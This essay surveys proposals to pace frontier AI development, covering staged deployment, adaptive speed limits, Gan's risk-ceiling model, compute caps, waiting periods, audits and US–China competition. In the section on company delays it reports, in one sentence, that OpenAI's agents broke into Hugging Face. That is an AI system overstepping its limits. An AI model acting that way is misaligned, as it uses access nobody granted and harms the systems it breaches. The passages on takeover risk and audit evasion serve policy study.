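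Each stage adds evidence. If the physician finds no serious error among 100 patients, the true error rate is probably below 3%, and after 500 it is probably below 0.6%. Mistakes take longer to find when the physician checks only a sample. If one prescription in 100 were wrong and the physician checked 20 a week, she would find the first mistake after about five weeks on average. Patients should be able to undo most mistakes made in that time by stopping a cream, because the AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. It can't prescribe isotretinoin, an acne drug taken by mouth that can cause severe birth defects. The short list probably does as much as the physician's checks to keep the trial reversible.

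On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless taxis from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026) reports that the company then suspended driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but kept its cars running on city streets. Waymo said the incidents caused no collisions or injuries. The state therefore acted on near misses, and it restricted only freeway driving, where they had occurred.

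The suspension may also have put some passengers at more risk. Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles found 82% fewer injury crashes than among comparable human drivers. If that also holds on freeways, passengers who switched to an ordinary car were less safe. But the figure is the company's own average, and it is weak evidence of how the cars handle a rare road closure.

In both cases, one operator controls every copy of the system, supervisors can see failures fairly quickly, and an early failure is unlikely to be catastrophic. Staged deployment works poorly for open weights because the first two conditions don't hold, and the third may not. A developer can offer a model as a hosted service for six months and publish the weights only if that goes well, and the delay also gives defenders time to prepare. But publication itself can't happen in stages, because a developer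 who gives the weights to 100 people, then 500, can't expect the copies to stay with them. After publication, no one can withdraw the model from one dangerous use, the way California did with freeways.

Staged release to customers also does not restrict a model that a developer uses only internally. Rules for such models have to limit how fast the developer scales up or improves its technology.

### An adaptive speed limit

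Koh and Sanguanmoo ask what a regulator should do when a company knows more about a technology than the regulator does and cares less about the harm. In their model, the company decides in each period how far to scale the technology up. Society gains from more of the technology if it is good and loses if it is bad. The company and the regulator learn which it is as time passes and as the technology is used, but the company may learn more. The company is also more willing to take risks, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or bears only part of the harm.

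An adaptive speed limit sets a maximum scale for each period. The regulator sets the limit at the scale it would choose itself, given what it knows at the time. The company may choose any scale up to that limit. For example, a regulator might let a company supply a diagnostic tool to 10% of hospitals in the first year, and to 30% in the second if no serious faults appear. Otherwise, the limit stays at 10%.

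The first theorem is that no other rule, including a tax, offers a better worst-case guarantee. Under this rule, society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had controlled the technology itself, whatever the company privately knows and however much risk it wants to take.

For example, suppose a technology brings a benefit of 10 if it is good and a loss of 40 if it is harmful, and the company receives the whole benefit but bears only a quarter of the loss. Ignoring later periods, society gains from using the technology if the chance of harm is below 20%, while the company gains if it is below 50%. A company that chooses to stay under the limit must therefore think the chance of harm is above 50%. Society is better off for its restraint, so the regulator never needs to push it to go faster.

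The guarantee is fairly modest, however. The rule makes good use of the regulator's knowledge but doesn't get companies to reveal what they are hiding, so a company that privately puts the chance of harm at 30% will still go up to the limit.

The second theorem is about whether the regulator will stick to its rule. A company that expects the rule to change might speed up or hold back to influence the new one. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if, at every later point, no replacement would do at least as well in every case and better in some. They prove that if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee. The result is useful to governments because they can seldom bind their successors.

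Both proofs assume that a company can stop scaling up a technology but can't scale it back down. That is too pessimistic for a hosted service, since California made Waymo scale back. A regulator with that power may be able to allow faster growth at first, provided that the damage done before it acts is tolerable. The assumption is realistic for open weights, but the model has another problem there, because the developer no longer controls the number of copies once people can download them. Any speed limit would have to apply before the weights are published.

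The model also has only one company, so it leaves out competition. Koh and Sanguanmoo report that both results still hold when the model includes time to make the technology safer. They leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They also judge that, in hindsight, the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments seems premature, because continued scaling taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

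### A ceiling on risk and a deadline on delay

Gan studies a regulator that promises both a risk ceiling and a development deadline. The ceiling limits the hazard of catastrophe in any month, where a catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI. The deadline limits how late any milestone may arrive, so that a rival country doesn't overtake. Whether a regulator can keep both promises depends on how much safety research reduces the danger, which nobody has measured.

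In the model, a developer divides its computing power among customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The monthly hazard is

[h(F) + k(F) × v] × e^(−S),

where F is the capability of the best model and v is how fast it is rising. The hazard of operating that model is h, the extra hazard per unit of new capability is k, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

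Gan's example covers the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months. With no safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, high enough to expect a catastrophe within weeks. The ceiling on this hazard is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 0.016 each.

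The final hazard is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it about 5.8 times. With all computing power devoted to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the total is roughly 17 months. The deadline allows a delay of 12 months, so the developer has 18 + 12 = 30 months.

Seventeen months fits easily within 30, but the developer also needs computing power to build the models, and safety research may be less productive than Gan assumes. If it is only 57% as productive, the 17 months become 30, and if it is any less productive than that, no rule can satisfy both promises.

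In Gan's solution, the developer puts all its computing power into safety research for a year, then follows its original development path 12 months late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so the same capability research needs 12.5% of it instead of 50%, and the rest can go to safety. The developer can keep both promises this way if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. If it is between 57% and 69% as productive, nobody knows whether some other plan would work.

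At 69%, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, against 75% for development at full speed with the assumed productivity. Customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and all of it over the first two, because they receive nothing until month 30. The model leaves out that a company without customers for two and a half years would need someone else to pay for its chips. If safety research is as productive as assumed, a plan with 7.5 months of learning also leaves an 8% risk, and customers lose 4.1% of the value over five years, though still about half over the first two.

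These figures follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from data. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk, the 12 months before a rival catches up, and a 40% risk under a strict safety regime. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause and inferred the productivity of safety research from the fall in risk from 75% to 40%. Other forecasts are much lower. The forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5% to 10%. A lower starting risk doesn't change the 57% and 69% thresholds, because Gan lowers the ceiling in proportion, but the same sacrifice by customers then reduces the risk by less.

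A monthly ceiling can also be less strict than it sounds. A constant hazard of 0.0492 a month for 30 months gives a 77% chance of catastrophe. Gan's plans carry a much lower risk only because they stay well below the ceiling most of the time. A limit on the total hazard would control the overall risk more directly.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies urged the US government to support international work on technology and rules for controlling the pace of automated AI research. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI were among them. The signatories did not call for an immediate slowdown. They argued that AI may soon automate AI research, that society may then need more time, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In a personal comment, Ilya Sutskever, who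 runs the AI company Safe Superintelligence, warned that pacing works only if it is international, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

The AI Futures Project wants a far longer delay. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, which it calls a recommendation and not a prediction, the United States and China put off superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes this as slowing down so that the world is ready when superintelligence comes.

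*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, sets out four options for the United States alone. Gan tested versions of them under ten assumptions about how safety research works, starting each time from a 75% risk.

| Option | Example | What an inspector must check | Change in risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause in capability research | All computing power serves customers | That no chips train or improve models | 21 to 68 lower, if the freed chips do safety research instead |
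| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for customers, 25% for safety research | How the company uses its chips | 15 to 71 lower |
| Older models for AI research | Only models at least nine months old | Which model the researchers use | From 36 lower to 12 higher |
| Maximum risk | 1% per company per month | The risk itself | From 74 lower to 24 higher |

The AI Futures Project thinks the maximum risk threshold would be ideal but needs the most preparation. Gan's results suggest it is also one of the less dependable options. Slowing down can increase the danger if safety research achieves little, because developers spend longer operating dangerous models without learning how to make them safer. If safety research achieves nothing, minimum shares raise the risk by 5.4 points and a rule requiring older models raises it by 16.8.

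*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), published by the same group, proposes a simpler rule. Companies would disclose how they use their computing power, auditors would check the figures, and no company could devote more than 15% of its computing power to capability research. In one illustration of a similar shift, capability research falls from 64% of a company's computing power to 19%, while the share for customers rises from 19% to 51%. So customers would gain computing power under this rule, whereas Gan's plan cuts them off. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (a rapid acceleration driven by AI that improves AI) by a year.

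Amodei's proposals fall between the July statement and the AI Futures Project's plan. In his September essay, which followed the Hugging Face breach, he proposes three steps: embedded evaluators in every frontier company, common safety standards and limits on speed among democratic countries, and then an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or act on their own, and studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He argues that researchers can learn much more from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

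Gan's model gives this argument some support. If safety research triples in productivity as AI improves, and half of what researchers learned early on stops being useful, the best time to start a 12-month pause is about nine months into the 18-month period. But waiting those nine months only lowers the final risk to 27%, compared with 30% for pausing immediately.

In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, outside testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the whole frontier. The government could block both public releases and internal use. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws in most areas and keep companies liable for harm caused by their carelessness. He still considers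 a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

The AI Futures Project disagrees with Amodei. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind. They disagree partly about how long it will take to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, while Lifland expects that to take many years.

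In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026), also writing for the group, objects to rules that stop a company only when it can't show that its next model is safe. Westover compares relying on such rules to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thinks. A thief could also steal a company's research methods even if the company never deployed a dangerous model. IFP, an American think tank, is more worried about slowing down too soon, because that could delay new medicines and economic growth. It would first define which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks, and encourage companies to move computing power and staff to other work only after they cross a threshold.

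The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September, requires much less than any of these proposals. None of its four layers of oversight limits how fast a company may advance. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord binding. Even then, it would only require companies to check their models, though its auditors might produce records that could support a later speed limit.

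### What companies have actually delayed

In his November essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of data. According to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights and improve its own alignment work. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the delay and that the company would wait longer if necessary. OpenAI had also paused some training that summer, but only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

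Anthropic will also try a shorter version of the waiting period Amodei wants in law. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using the model in research aimed at making future models more capable.

The AI Futures Project has estimated how much time such measures gain. Its estimates for waiting periods assume that companies apply them throughout the period of rapid progress.

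| Measure | Status | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 15% cap on capability research | Proposed | About a year for the intelligence explosion |
| Waiting period of 60 to 90 days | Proposed | About 2 months for full automation of AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work |
| Waiting period of 14 days | Anthropic has committed to try it | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks for the same milestones |
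| Six-week delay in pretraining | Anthropic has done it | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland puts the effect at two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates it. Both could be right, because Anthropic may have given up a good part of its lead over competitors, but its researchers kept working during the six weeks, so dangerous AI was delayed much less.

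The estimates come from one group's model and have wide margins of error. Anthropic is the only source for the delay, and outsiders can't easily tell whether the company would have needed some of the six weeks anyway. Embedded evaluators could check this if they had access to the training schedule.

### Rivals in China

The most common objection to a slowdown is that China would use the time to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads by four to eight months and that China would need about a year to catch up if frontier AI stopped advancing. A pause of several years would therefore eliminate the lead.

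In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) replies that months are the wrong measure of the US lead. The United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. As AI takes over more research, computing power increasingly determines how many AI systems a country can run as researchers, so the country with more of it can speed up again if it has to.

The arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose American companies have nine units of computing power and Chinese companies have one. If the Americans use 15% of theirs for capability research and the Chinese use 64%, the Americans use 1.35 units and the Chinese use 0.64, less than half as much. But if three American companies divide the 1.35 units equally and don't share their results, each has 0.45 units, less than a single Chinese programme that pooled all 0.64. Parrack considers this possibility, along with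 the danger that export controls on chips fail.

Slower American progress could also slow progress in China. If Chinese companies improve their models partly by distilling American ones, they would have less to copy. The effect would be weaker if they depend mainly on their own research.

Amodei wants to use the American lead over China to slow down, and to protect that lead with tighter controls on chips. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions. It is enough for a delay of months, but the many years that Lifland thinks necessary would require an agreement with China. In September, China's foreign ministry dismissed the call for a slowdown as fearmongering. Amodei's essay does mention a first step by the two governments, a new hotline for reporting AI incidents.

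### Checking that companies comply

A speed limit works only if someone can tell when a company breaks it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost every proposal depends on audits of computing power, including proposals that don't mention them. To enforce a waiting period, for example, inspectors need to check more than which model the researchers are using. A company could run its newest model in an unmonitored data centre, and the inspectors would see only the older one.

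When a limit is tight, even a small amount of hidden research matters. If a company may spend 15% of its computing power on capability research and secretly spends another 5%, it exceeds the limit by a third. Large data centres are hard to conceal, but inspectors also need to know how the chips inside are being used.

Gan points out that safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research than training is from serving customers. For example, teaching a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and a better product. A company with a 25% minimum for safety research would have an incentive to count such work towards it. Auditors could require companies to publish the research, which would make mislabelling easier to spot but might also help competitors.

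A post by elifland and romeo (2026), *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, compares limits on computing power (caps) with limits on which models researchers may use (lags). It rates caps as similar to lags or slightly better, but describes a combination as ideal because a cap slows research immediately while a lag has more lasting effects. The preference is tentative, and if one policy is much easier to achieve, the post recommends backing that one.

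### Companies that set their own limits

Critics also doubt that companies that profit from speed should decide how fast they can safely deploy. Anthropic's voluntary waiting period is less than a quarter of the 60-day minimum that its chief executive suggests for everyone. The difference may be because a company that waits alone falls behind its competitors, which it wouldn't if they all waited too.

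Amodei defends voluntary action by arguing that good practices spread. Anthropic asks new employees who chose it for a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz accepts that this happens but thinks the tradeoff is bad, because Anthropic has to stay near the front to set an example, which encourages others to race. He also considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate.

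Amodei's proposed law would let the government stop companies rather than leave the decision to them. But Westover argues that outside control can also fail, because nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Auditors would have to rely on debatable judgments while under heavy pressure to approve, and a company might carry on as before with official approval. Lifland agrees that disputes over these judgments are unavoidable, but still prefers having the government decide to trusting companies to weigh risks to the public against their own profits.

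### Slowing down without building institutions

A slowdown can also waste the time it provides. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) complains that nobody knows what pacing would mean in practice or how to enforce it. He expects governments to try it anyway once rapid progress or repeated accidents frighten them, and warns that they will adopt a flawed design if no workable one exists. He also thinks stopping and then resuming in a worse position would be a blunder.

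Setting up the necessary institutions could take much of the delay. If a government slows AI for a year but needs nine months to hire auditors and agree on what they should measure, it has only three months of reliable enforcement. Larsen and Dean accept that the year they hope to gain probably wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to spend it on a more durable agreement. To save some of the setup time, companies could start disclosing how they use their computing power now, and governments could train inspectors before they decide on a limit.

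*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) lists restraint, progress in safety research and the ability to measure risk as three things that safe development needs. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity. The essay favours building the capacity to slow down and argues that even limited or temporary success could help a great deal. It also warns that, as people learn more, a particular slowdown may turn out to do more harm than good.

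The AI Futures Project warns that if computing power sits unused under an international agreement, developers could use it all at once when the agreement lapses, and AI might then advance faster than if there had been no agreement. Governments could reduce this danger by directing the unused chips to serving customers and safety research, and by raising the limit in steps. They would still need a way to stop companies from switching all those chips back to capability research when the limit expired.
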